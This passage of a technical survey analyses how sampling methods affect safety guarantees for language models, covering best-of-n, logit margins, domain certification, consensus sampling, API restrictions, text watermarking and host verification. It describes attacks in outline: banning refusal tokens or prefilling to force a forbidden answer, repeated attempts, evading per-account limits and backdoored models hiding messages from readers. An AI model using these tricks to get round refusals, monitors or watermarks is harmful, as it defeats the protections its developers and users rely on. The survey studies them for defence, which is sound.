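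Their method relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. The theorem is stated for any measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose a response is good only if its score is between the 80th and 90th percentiles or above the 99th. Best-of-n then returns a good response 34 percent of the time at $n = 7$, 29 percent at $n = 22$ and 35 percent at $n = 40$, so true quality has two turning points. The theorem holds if true quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it. A developer who can't assume this has to test the exact $n$ that the system will use.

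Huang and colleagues replace picking the top-scoring response with a random acceptance step, based on the chi-squared divergence, that limits how much any response's probability can grow. They prove that performance then never drops below a set level, however large $n$ is. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model, this turned the 5.6 percent loss into a 0.9 percent gain, which is within the margin of error of no change. The method made no clear difference with the largest reward model.

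Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal when success is measured by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the selected response to a reference response. It still over-optimizes when $n$ is too large. But win rate is a poor measure of rare failures. If 1.6 percent of responses are dangerous, they can lower the win rate by at most 1.6 percentage points, and better wording in other responses could easily make up for that.

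### Testing whether a model lacks an ability

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous, such as write a program that breaks into a particular system. That argument fails if the model succeeds at the task, and a user may be able to check each attempt. A user who runs every program and keeps the one that works is doing best-of-n with a perfect scoring rule, so their chance of success is exactly the upper limit, $1-(1-p)^n$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a 10 percent chance per attempt becomes 99.5 percent with 50 attempts.

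A test that scores single attempts would give 10 percent, and one that lets a reward model choose among 50 attempts could also give a figure that is far too low. Yano and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose quickly with $n$, while the accuracy of the reward model's choices often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. In their bell-curve model, a perfect checker's failure rate shrinks exponentially with $n$, but a reward model's shrinks only as a power of $n$, even when its highest scores favour correct answers.

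How much selection helps depends on how hard the responses are to check. A user might check thousands of programs, since running one takes seconds, but might be able to check only a few chemical procedures, since each requires a laboratory.

Training can also affect single attempts and the best of many attempts differently. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses cases in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowers the quality of the best of $n$ responses when $n$ is large. An earlier version of a model might therefore be more useful to a persistent attacker than its single-attempt score suggests.

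To show that a user is unlikely to succeed, a tester must make many more attempts than the user will, even if none of them succeeds. If a tester sees no successes in 100 independent attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the success rate is 3 percent per attempt. At that rate, a user who can make and check 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5 percent, the tester needs about 5,800 attempts without a success, or 58 for each attempt the user can check.

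## Whether a guarantee can hold for every sampler

A developer who doesn't know which sampler will run would like a guarantee that covers all of them. No guarantee can cover literally every sampler if some response would violate the guaranteed property. But a guarantee can cover a limited class of samplers, and a developer can also build one into the sampler.

### The argument against

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

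1. The weights give every finite response a positive probability.
2. For any response, some sampler makes that response likely or even certain.
3. So if any response would violate a property, the property fails under some sampler.

The first premise follows from the softmax, apart from rounding. It means that the set of possible responses can't show whether a model is safe. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model trained only on openly licensed text and a model that has memorized copyrighted novels can produce the same responses, since both use a softmax. The models differ only in how likely each response is.

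The easiest way to satisfy the second premise is with a sampler that ignores the model's probabilities and prints a stored text. The objection is that the sampler alone causes the failure. It would print the same text if the weights were random numbers, so the failure is not evidence about the weights. Because the argument applies equally to every model, it can't help anyone choose between them.

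Excluding samplers that store the forbidden answer doesn't make the guarantee hold, because other samplers can still elicit that answer from the model. In the four-token example, someone who knows only how refusals begin can write a sampler that bans the refusal tokens A, B and C. The sampler then always picks D, and the model generates the whole forbidden answer from its weights.

The probability ratio measures how much a sampler contributes. Raising the probability of D from 0.001 to 1 multiplies it by 1,000, so the sampler contributes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits of information, and the trained model supplies nearly all of D. If an untrained network gives all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, forcing it to write a particular 300-token recipe takes about 5,000 bits, because the sampler has to specify every token.

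The impossibility argument is therefore correct, but it depends on samplers that may change the model's probabilities without limit. A guarantee about the weights is more informative if it covers every sampler that changes those probabilities by a limited amount.

### When no response becomes more than M times likelier

Let $P(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under plain sampling and $Q(y)$ its probability under another sampler. Suppose that $Q(y)$ is at most $M$ times $P(y)$ for every response. If the failure probability under plain sampling is at most $\varepsilon$, adding up the failures gives

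$$\sum_{y \text{ fails}} Q(y) \;\le\; M \sum_{y \text{ fails}} P(y) \;\le\; M\varepsilon$$

A bound of one in a million under plain sampling becomes one in ten thousand for every sampler with $M$ up to 100, including future samplers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses the same inequality to compare a system with a model known to be safe.

The table gives the smallest $M$ that works for every possible next-token distribution, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

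| Sampler | M for one token | M for a 500-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Exact speculative decoding | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-n on whole responses | n | n |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1.11 | about $10^{23}$ |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 2,000 | about $10^{1650}$ |
| Greedy decoding | 100,000 | $10^{2500}$ |
| Temperature above 1 | no bound | no bound |

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose tokens and the large model check several of them at once. If the draft model gives token $v$ probability $d(v)$ and the large model gives it $P(v)$, the exact version accepts a proposed $v$ with probability $\min(1, P(v)/d(v))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, P(v) - d(v))$. Accepted proposals contribute $\min(d(v), P(v))$ to the probability of $v$, and replacements contribute the remaining $\max(0, P(v) - d(v))$. The total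 is $P(v)$, so $M$ is 1 and every guarantee about plain sampling carries over unchanged.

For example, an inaccurate draft model might propose the forbidden token D 20 percent of the time. The large model gives D a probability of 0.001, so the software accepts one in 200 of these proposals, and D still appears once in a thousand responses. A faster version that accepted more proposals would have a larger $M$.

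For best-of-n, the n-fold bound from the previous section gives $M = n$. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences for best-of-n, a family of distances that give more weight to the largest probability ratios as their order increases. In the limit of infinite order, only the largest ratio counts, and the bound becomes $\log n$, which again gives $M = n$.

Nucleus sampling divides the probabilities of the tokens it keeps by their total, which is at least $p$. This can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most $1/p$, or about 1.11 for $p = 0.9$. Over 500 tokens, these factors can multiply to $(1/0.9)^{500}$, or about $10^{23}$. A guarantee for plain sampling therefore implies nothing about nucleus sampling at this length unless it bounds the failure probability well below $10^{-23}$.

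Top-k sampling can weaken a guarantee more, because it gives all of the probability to the k most likely tokens, and the top 50 of 100,000 tokens might originally hold only 0.05 percent of it. Greedy decoding gives all of the probability to one token, whose original probability might be little more than 1/100,000.

For temperatures above 1, no finite $M$ works for every distribution. If one token has nearly all of the probability and another has $10^{-12}$, temperature 2 raises the unlikely token to about $10^{-6}$, a millionfold increase. A token that started at $10^{-20}$ would become ten billion times more likely. A bound exists only if the gap between the highest and lowest logits has a limit $g$. One token's probability then grows by a factor of at most $e^{g(1-1/T)}$. With $g = 30$ and $T = 2$, the bound is about 3.3 million.

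### Why the worst cases overstate typical change

Nucleus sampling reaches a factor of $10^{23}$ only if the kept tokens' probabilities sum to exactly 0.9 at all 500 steps. At many steps, the top token alone has a probability above 0.99, so the factor for that step is at most 1.01. If the kept probabilities summed to 0.99 at every step, the factor for the whole response would be about 150.

The largest ratio also applies to the response whose probability rises most, which need not be a failure. In the four-token example, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ multiplies the probabilities of the refusals A and B by 1.02 and makes D impossible. In the experiments by Suresh and colleagues with responses of up to 32 tokens, the bound for $p = 0.9$ would allow failures to become 29 times as likely. The number of risky prompts barely changed, although the risk of individual prompts may have changed.

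The share of plain samples that can become much likelier is also limited. The ratio $Q(y)/P(y)$ averages at most 1 over responses from plain sampling, so the responses that become more than 1,000 times likelier must have had a combined probability below 0.1 percent. Common behaviour therefore cannot become that much likelier, but rare failures could.

The locked loops that Chen and Wang found come very close to the worst case. If each token of a repeated passage has a probability of exactly 0.9, plain sampling has a probability of about $10^{-23}$ of continuing the repetition for 500 tokens, while nucleus sampling with $p = 0.9$ is certain to continue it. A guarantee for plain sampling therefore cannot replace testing with the truncation that will be used when the property is open-ended, such as "no endless repetition".

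### The margin condition

A condition on the logits can cover temperatures above 1, where the M-fold comparison fails. Suppose that after every prompt and every partial response, the logit $z_f$ of a forbidden token is at least $m$ below the highest logit $z_{\max}$. The softmax denominator is at least as large as the top token's term, so

$$P_T(f) \;\le\; \frac{e^{z_f/T}}{e^{z_{\max}/T}} \;\le\; e^{-m/T}$$

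Truncation doesn't weaken this bound, because top-k and nucleus sampling always keep the top token, and rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two kept tokens. The forbidden token is either removed or remains at most $e^{-m/T}$ times as likely as the top token.

Multiplying by the number of tokens gives an upper bound on the chance that the forbidden token appears anywhere in the response. The table uses $m = 20$ and 1,000 tokens.

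| Temperature | Chance per token, at most | Chance in 1,000 tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $4 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 1 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2 in a million |
| 1.5 | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.16% |
| 2 | $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4.5% |

The bound rises with temperature, so a bound computed at temperature 2 also holds at every lower temperature, with or without truncation. To keep the total at one in a million up to temperature 2, the margin would have to be about 41. The margin $m$ in the four-token example is much smaller: A is 900 times as likely as D at temperature 1, so $m$ is $\ln 900$, or 6.8. At temperature 2 the bound is then 3.3 percent, compared with the true value of 2.3 percent.

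Some samplers fall outside the class. Beam search ranks whole responses, so it could accept one very unlikely token if the tokens after it were predictable enough. The argument also fails for a truncation rule that can drop the top token. If the sampler adds or subtracts up to $b$ from each logit before applying the temperature, as a repetition penalty might, the margin can shrink from $m$ to $m - 2b$.

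A developer can impose the condition but can't establish it by testing, because there are too many possible prefixes to check. Du and colleagues proved that a transformer's hidden states stay within a bounded region, so the gaps between its logits are bounded too. Subtracting a large enough constant from one token's logit therefore keeps it below the others by any margin the developer chooses. This works well for a special token that should never appear in a response, such as a marker reserved for internal use.

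### Harmful meaning has no single forbidden token

Instructions for making a nerve agent consist mostly of ordinary tokens, such as "heat", "add", numbers and units. These tokens also appear in cooking recipes, so a developer can't suppress them. A chemical's name can usually be built from smaller tokens even if its own token is suppressed, and an answer could avoid the name altogether.

A weaker assumption would be that every wording of the forbidden answer includes at least one token, possibly a different one for each wording, whose logit is at least $m$ below the top one at that step. The bound then has to cover every low-ranked token in the vocabulary, which multiplies it by up to 100,000. For $m = 20$ and 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, the bound rises from 2 in a million to about 21 percent. Lowering it to 2 in a million again would require a margin of about 31.5 at temperature 1 and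 63 at temperature 2.

Real models often don't meet even this weaker condition. In the response that leaked the price of a driving test, the least likely token had a probability of 0.18, so its margin was at most about 1.5.

A proof also needs an exact definition of failure. Suresh and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. A logit margin can give a guarantee about a banned token across many samplers, but nobody knows how to state the corresponding condition on the logits for a banned meaning.

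### Domain certification

Developers can instead make the sampler part of the guarantee. Constrained decoding does this to guarantee the output's format. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do it to restrict topics, so that a medical chatbot, for example, can't give advice on tax fraud.

Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. A large model $L$ writes the responses, and a small guide model $G$, trained only on text from the permitted domain, checks them. For a prompt $x$, VALID takes these steps:

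1. Draw a response $y$ from the large model and count its tokens, $N$.
2. Compute the response's probability under each model. The guide sees only the response, not the prompt.
3. Return the response if $L(y \mid x) \le 2^{cN} G(y)$, where $c$ is a threshold that the developer sets.
4. Otherwise try again, up to $R$ times in total, and then decline to answer.

Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt, the probability that this system returns $y$ is at most

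$$R \cdot 2^{cN} \cdot G(y)$$

The bound follows from the test in step 3. Each try draws $y$ with probability $L(y \mid x)$. If the system accepts $y$, the test ensures that this probability is at most $2^{cN} G(y)$. There are at most $R$ tries, so the system outputs $y$ with probability at most $R \, 2^{cN} G(y)$. If the system rejects $y$, the probability of outputting it is zero.

The prompt doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound holds for every jailbreak, including future ones. Suppose the large model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is about medicine and 0.01 if it is about tax fraud. With $c = 2$, the large model's probability may be up to four times the guide's per token. The medical answer passes with a ratio of 2, and the tax answer fails with a ratio of 10. With one try, no prompt can make the system give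 that tax answer with a probability above $0.04^{50}$, or about $10^{-70}$.

A prompt that makes the large model more likely to write the tax answer also makes the system more likely to reject it. To get the answer past the check, an attacker has to find a prompt under which the large model would hardly ever write it.

The proof requires $L(y \mid x)$ to be the probability with which the system actually draws $y$, including the effects of temperature and truncation. Software can easily violate this condition. For example, if a system picked tokens greedily but calculated the ratio with probabilities at temperature 1, a forbidden answer could pass the check and appear every time, despite a bound of $10^{-70}$.

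### What domain certification costs and covers

The method rejects some good answers. In the medical test, the large model was Llama 3 (8B), and the guide had 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues required a bound of $10^{-5}$ for every response in a test set of non-medical answers. With one try per prompt, the system rejected 15 percent of genuine medical answers. When rejected answers were also counted as wrong, the score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent, and to 47.7 percent with a bound of $10^{-10}$.

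The bound applies to each response separately, but a guarantee has to cover all of them together. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about $10^{-9}$ for a system that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one out-of-domain response a year. That bound is enough if only one text is forbidden. But if 30 words in that text each have an interchangeable synonym, the text has $2^{30}$ possible wordings, more than a billion, and their separate bounds add up to more than 1.

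The M-fold comparison can cover all the wordings at once if the guide replaces plain sampling. For responses of $N$ tokens, $M = R \cdot 2^{cN}$. With one try ($R = 1$), $c = 2$ and $N = 50$, $M$ is about $10^{30}$, so the guide's total probability for all forbidden answers of that length would have to be far below $10^{-30}$ for the bound to be useful. Emde and colleagues consider this total impractical to compute, so they report the worst bound in a finite test set.

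The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, which makes the bound immune to jailbreaks but also causes mistakes. For example, "once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due, but a tax chatbot could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower, and the guide wouldn't reject it. Emde and colleagues add that a small guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot off the subject of tax fraud, but it can't ensure that the medical advice is sound, and a general-purpose assistant has no narrow domain for it to enforce.

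### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues instead assume that a developer has several models and believes that some of them are safe, without knowing which. One model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular prompt triggers. It might also hide messages in ordinary text, which can be impossible to detect by reading the text.

Consensus sampling takes the number of models that the developer assumes to be safe, $s$, and a maximum number of rounds, $R$. In each round it does the following:

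1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Ask every model how probable that response is.
3. Return the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest answers divided by the average of all the answers. Otherwise, start the next round.

If no round returns a response, the system abstains. A response that only one model finds likely has a very low chance of acceptance.

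For any prompt and any set of unsafe responses, the theorem bounds the failure probability by $R$ times the average failure probability of the $s$ safest models. The chance of drawing a response in step 1 is its average probability over all the models. Multiplying this by the chance of accepting the response cancels that average and leaves the average of the response's $s$ lowest probabilities. That is no higher than its average probability over the $s$ safest models, whichever they are. Summing over the unsafe responses and the rounds gives the bound. Running the algorithm doesn't require defining which responses are unsafe.

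Suppose two models have the probabilities in the four-token example and a third has a backdoor that makes it always produce the forbidden answer D. Picking a model at random would produce D 33 percent of the time. With $s = 2$, consensus sampling has a 0.001 probability of producing D in a given round and a probability of about 0.5 of refusing. Over up to five rounds, it produces D 0.19 percent of the time and abstains 3 percent of the time. The theorem's upper bound for D is 0.5 percent.

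More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a weaker bound. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the models' probabilities can achieve a lower worst-case risk factor than their algorithm does without abstaining more. They also show that with $R$ rounds, a malicious model can hide at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits of a secret in each response, which is 4 bits for 15 rounds.

### The need for overlap

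The chance that the system abstains after $R$ rounds is $(1-Z)^R$, where $Z$ is the chance that a single round returns a response. $Z$ depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is how much probability they give to the same responses. With three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 keeps the chance of abstaining to at most $0.9^R$, or about 12 percent after 20 rounds.

Two good models can overlap far less than that on long text. Suppose a response involves 100 independent choices between two equally good wordings, and one model picks the first wording 70 percent of the time while the other picks it 30 percent. The overlap is then below 0.02 percent, even though every response from either model is fine. If the third model is malicious and shares almost no responses with the other two, the system needs more than 8,000 rounds to answer even half the time, and the risk bound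 grows by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap may shrink exponentially with response length. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

The experiment with real models used images. Two sources sampled normally from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, while a third used the same model to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Zero failures in 30 prompts is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 12 percent.

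In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on language models and showed that it can be useless when the models' outputs overlap little. They trained two models to end every response with a joke, and also gave each model an unwanted habit of starting with its own code word. Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests because each model's responses began with a word that the other would hardly ever write. Abstaining was safe, but it produced no usable responses. In a second test, with models that had learned to give bad medical advice, the algorithm returned almost no medical answers. Both tests assumed that only one model was safe, which makes the algorithm especially cautious.

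*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that returns one of the rejected responses, instead of abstaining, if every round fails. The proof treats $Z$ as fixed, so the chance of this happening becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. With a $Z$ of 0.0001 and 100 rounds, however, the system would return a rejected response 99 percent of the time, and the proof gives no useful limit on how often that response is unsafe.

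Even with enough overlap, consensus sampling can't help when the models fail together. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models. The bound also covers only one response, so risk accumulates over repeated requests.

### Agreement at every token

Checking agreement after each token avoids most abstentions. One rule that Narang and colleagues propose assigns each token the lowest probability any of the models gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. On the test with the jokes and code words, 305 of 320 responses kept the joke and none began with a code word.

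This rule does not preserve the bound on whole responses because it rescales the probabilities at every step. If the lowest probabilities add up to 0.9 each time, rescaling can multiply a response's probability by 1.11 per token, or by $10^{23}$ over 500 tokens, the same as for nucleus sampling.

In Anchored Decoding, He and colleagues keep a bound by giving each token a budget. The method mixes the next-token distributions of a powerful model and a safe model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step, it moves as far towards the powerful model as the budget allows and saves any unused budget for later tokens. Together, the budgets limit the distance between the whole system and the safe model. With Llama 3.1 (70B) and a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters, the method removed at least 75 percent of the excess copying from novels and slowed generation by a factor of about 1.1.

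The strength of the guarantee depends on how the method measures distance. The main version limits the KL divergence, which is an average. The smallest total budget tested was 20, for responses of 200 tokens. If that budget is in nats, it would allow a failure probability of almost 9 percent even with a safe model whose failure probability was $10^{-100}$. The measured reduction in copying is therefore much better evidence for this version than its formal bound is.

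He and colleagues also give a version that limits the largest probability ratio. With the same budget of 20, no response can be more than $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times as likely as under the safe model. If the safe model's failure probability were $10^{-12}$, the system's would be at most 0.05 percent. This version produced more fluent but less factually accurate text for a given reduction in copying.

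## Who controls the sampler after release

Domain certification, consensus sampling and Anchored Decoding protect users only if whoever runs the model uses these methods. A provider can fix the sampler for all its customers or let them change the settings. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model with any sampler.

### Providers that fix the sampler

Companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send prompts and settings. Temperature and top-p used to be standard settings, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have withdrawn them from many current models.

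| Models | What happens to a customer's temperature, top-p or top-k |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | The API returns an error for any non-default value |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The API can return an error |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Customers have to remove temperature and top-p |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Customers have to remove temperature and top-p unless they turn reasoning off |
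| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The API ignores all three |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | The guide tells developers to remove all three |

In its guide for customers switching models, Anthropic recommends steering the model with prompts instead, and adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. The entry on Haiku 5.5 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and the GPT-6 rules come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI had already limited some earlier models. According to an error message quoted in a developer forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, a small GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1.

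Google deprecated the three settings on July 21, 2026. It had earlier warned that temperatures below 1 could cause looping. Its guide to the July models says that the change applies to all later Gemini releases and that future model generations will return an error if the settings are used. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove them.

If a service ignores a sampling setting without returning an error, customers may not notice that the setting had no effect, which can ruin a safety test. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's own API rejects them. A researcher who compared five temperatures through OpenRouter would be running the same sampler five times, and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

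A provider can change the model and sampler behind a system that worked correctly when it launched. Since October 8, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the sampling settings. A customer who had tested the older model at temperature 0 would now be using different weights and a different sampler without having changed their own code.

### What customers can still change

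Some APIs also let customers influence which tokens a model picks by prefilling a response, which means writing its first words and having the model continue. In the four-token example, a customer who prefilled token D would get the forbidden answer every time, at any temperature. Anthropic rejects prefilled responses on Opus 4.7 and later models, and Google rejects them on Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite.

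Both companies suggest structured outputs as a replacement. These make the response follow a format that the customer specifies, so there is still a risk that the format leaves no room for a refusal. Customers also choose the maximum length and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The model generates its answer as a continuation of that reasoning, so a failure probability measured at low effort may not hold at high effort.

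A provider that fixes the temperature at 1 prevents customers from raising it to 2, but also from lowering it to 0.5 to be careful. In the four-token example, the lower temperature would have cut the failure probability from one in 1,000 to one in 817,000.

When reasoning is on, OpenAI also requires customers to remove the settings that return token probabilities. BEAVER and importance sampling both need those probabilities. Without them, an outside tester can only sample responses and count failures.

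### A fixed sampler still allows many attempts

With the temperature fixed at 1, a user needs about 2,300 requests for a 90 percent chance of seeing D at least once. At temperature 2, the user needs about 100. Fixing the temperature at 1 therefore makes this attack take about 23 times as many requests, but doesn't prevent it.

A provider can also limit the number of attempts, but not if the weights are open. Since October 2026, companies that build products on Claude have been able to label each request with the customer it is for. According to Anthropic, a restriction or ban can then apply to that one customer instead of the whole company. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a similar label for Gemini. Someone could still get around such limits by spreading requests over many accounts, so the limits only weakly support a promise that no failure will occur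 in $n$ responses.

### When customers can set the temperature

A provider that lets customers change the sampler needs a guarantee that covers every permitted combination of settings. The provider can reduce the number of combinations by restricting which settings customers can change together. For example, Anthropic let customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both.

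Testing the two ends of a temperature range is not enough, because the worst temperature can be in the middle. After the hypothetical fine-tuning attack described earlier, the refusal tokens A, B and C had probabilities of 0.36, 0.20 and 0.09, and the forbidden token D had 0.35. The power rule gives these failure probabilities:

| Temperature | Probability of D |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 0% |
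| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 35% |

As the temperature falls from 1, D first gains probability from B and C, which are less likely than D. Below about 0.2, D loses more to A than it gains from B and C. A provider that tested only temperatures 0 and 1 would underestimate the highest risk by 10 percentage points.

The margin condition avoids this problem, because a bound computed at the highest permitted temperature also holds at all lower ones. But the bound is useful only when the gap between the logits is large. Here D's logit is only 0.03 below A's, so the bound at temperature 1 is 97 percent.

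### Anthropic's text watermark

Some published commitments depend directly on the sampler. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and in July 2026 Anthropic signed a code of practice on how to do so. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU on or after August 2, 2026. Anthropic is also adding the mark to older models.

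The watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice and uses no hidden characters. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could equally be "overcast" or "grey", and an ordinary sampler picks one using a random number. The watermarking sampler instead uses a number computed from a secret key and the last few words. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, puts the number of words at four.

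A simplified version works in three steps:

1. Give each candidate token a segment of a line of length 1, as in ordinary sampling. "Overcast" might get the part from 0 to 0.5 and "grey" the rest.
2. Compute a point on the line from the key and the preceding words.
3. Pick the token whose segment contains that point.

To anyone without the key, the points look random, and each word comes up as often as it should. Someone with the key can recompute the point for every word in a text and check whether the word matches it.

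As Raschka points out, the watermarking happens entirely in the sampler, so Anthropic did not have to retrain any model. The watermark is not in the weights, so anyone who obtained them and ran them with an ordinary sampler would get unmarked text.

Claude's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It is more elaborate than the three steps above because it draws several candidate tokens at random and uses the key to choose among them. SynthID-Text therefore keeps some ordinary randomness, so a user who sends the same prompt a thousand times can get different responses, including rare failures. If the key and the preceding words fully determined every token, the response would be the same each time.

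### Why little randomness leaves little signal

Suppose a detector knows the key and the model's probabilities. Ordinary text matches the key at a given token with probability $P(v)$, while watermarked text always matches in the simplified version. Each match therefore multiplies the evidence for a watermark by $1/P(v)$. Measured in bits, or doublings, the average evidence per token is

$$H = \sum_v P(v)\,\log_2\frac{1}{P(v)}$$

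The average evidence that each token provides for a watermark is the entropy of the next-token distribution. A choice between two equally likely words provides 1 bit, so 20 such choices can make the text about a million times more likely with the watermark than without it. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and another has 0.001, the average is only 0.011 bits, and the same evidence takes about 1,750 tokens. A detector that doesn't know the model's probabilities would need more text in both cases.

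This is why some kinds of text carry little of the mark. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Code also often leaves little choice of the next word. When Claude only proofreads, most of the words are the human author's, and there may be too few corrections for the mark to be detected.

Sampler settings can also remove the randomness. In the original four-token example, the first token provides 0.55 bits of randomness at temperature 1 and 0.07 bits at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with $p = 0.85$ provide none, because both always pick A and leave no random choice for the key to replace.

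As of December 2026, Anthropic warns in a footnote on the support page that text from six older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. The models are Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6. Low temperatures and strict truncation reduce randomness, which would explain the warning for those settings. All six models came out before Opus 4.7, the first to reject non-default settings.

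The commitment has the parts that a guarantee needs, including a named sampler, but it does not promise certain detection. Anthropic notes that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove the mark, and that very short passages may contain too little of it. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and a detected one shows only that Claude probably processed it, perhaps as a proofreader. Companies that build products on Claude, including any that set their own temperature on one of the six models, also have to work out for themselves what the law requires of them.

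### Does the watermark change the answers?

Anthropic says it found in internal tests that watermarking had no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cites Google DeepMind's tests of the SynthID-Text watermark. Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's responses to real users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

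This is good evidence about ordinary answers but weak evidence about rare failures, because a dangerous response that appears once in 100,000 answers would have no visible effect on average ratings. A stronger argument is that in the simplified scheme, averaged over all possible keys, every token mathematically keeps the probability that the sampler would otherwise give it. A bound on the failure probability of one response therefore still holds on average over the keys, although a particular key could make some prompts riskier and others safer.

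### What a certificate says about open weights

The certificates that BEAVER produces remain true after a developer publishes a model's weights, because each one applies to specific weights and a specific sampler. If a certificate states that a prompt fails with a probability of at most 0.1 under plain sampling, anyone can repeat the calculation. Outside testers can check this more easily than a claim about a closed model, because they have access to the model's probabilities.

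The certificate does not cover the sampler a particular user runs. The M-fold comparison extends it to exact speculative decoding and, more loosely, to best-of-n, and a margin condition could cover a range of temperatures. But someone who wants the forbidden answer can ban the refusal tokens A, B and C, and none of these bounds account for that. They can also fine-tune the model or edit its weights, and the certificate does not apply to the modified model.

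Once a model's weights are public, users can skip any protection built into the sampler, including watermarks, format rules, VALID and consensus sampling. Even a constant that the developer subtracts from a forbidden token's logit is stored in a file, where a user can change it back. A guarantee about an open-weight model can therefore protect people who use the model as intended and help a company choose a model, but it can't constrain an attacker.

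### Differences between hosts

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which chooses the software, the number format and the default settings. The developer's own service may restrict sampling settings more than other hosts do. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, fixes top-p at 0.95 and allows only one response per request for at least one model on its own API. A company running the published Kimi weights on its own computers could use any values.

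Two hosts with identical settings can still run different samplers, because some programs truncate before applying the temperature and others truncate afterwards. The jailbreak study that Verma cites suggests that differences between programs matter in practice. A certificate for an open-weight model should therefore specify the settings, the exact weight files, the number format and the order of the sampling steps.

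### Checking what a host ran

A customer who has the published weights can check whether a host used them as stated. The simplest case is a host that claims to use greedy decoding. The customer runs the model on the prompt and the host's response, and compares each token of the response with the model's top choice at that point. Each comparison uses the host's own preceding text, so an early mismatch doesn't cause later ones.

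Because of rounding, even an honest host's output will not always match perfectly. At the rate of changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, a check requiring a perfect match over 400 tokens would reject about half of all honest responses. A check allowing up to five mismatches would reject only about one in 7,000, if the changes are independent. A host that secretly sampled, and picked a token other than the top one 10 percent of the time, would produce about 40 mismatches and almost never pass.

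When sampling is random, the customer and the host can agree on a seed. The seed and the weights then determine each token, apart from near ties. *DiFR* uses this to detect wrong settings, bugs and weights stored with fewer bits. It distinguished 4-bit copies of a model from the original within 300 tokens of output, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen altered run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

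Without a shared seed, a customer can look for tokens that the stated sampler could never pick. How many tokens this takes depends on how much probability the host should have dropped:

| Probability outside the stated sampler's support, per token | Tokens needed for a 95 percent chance of catching plain sampling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
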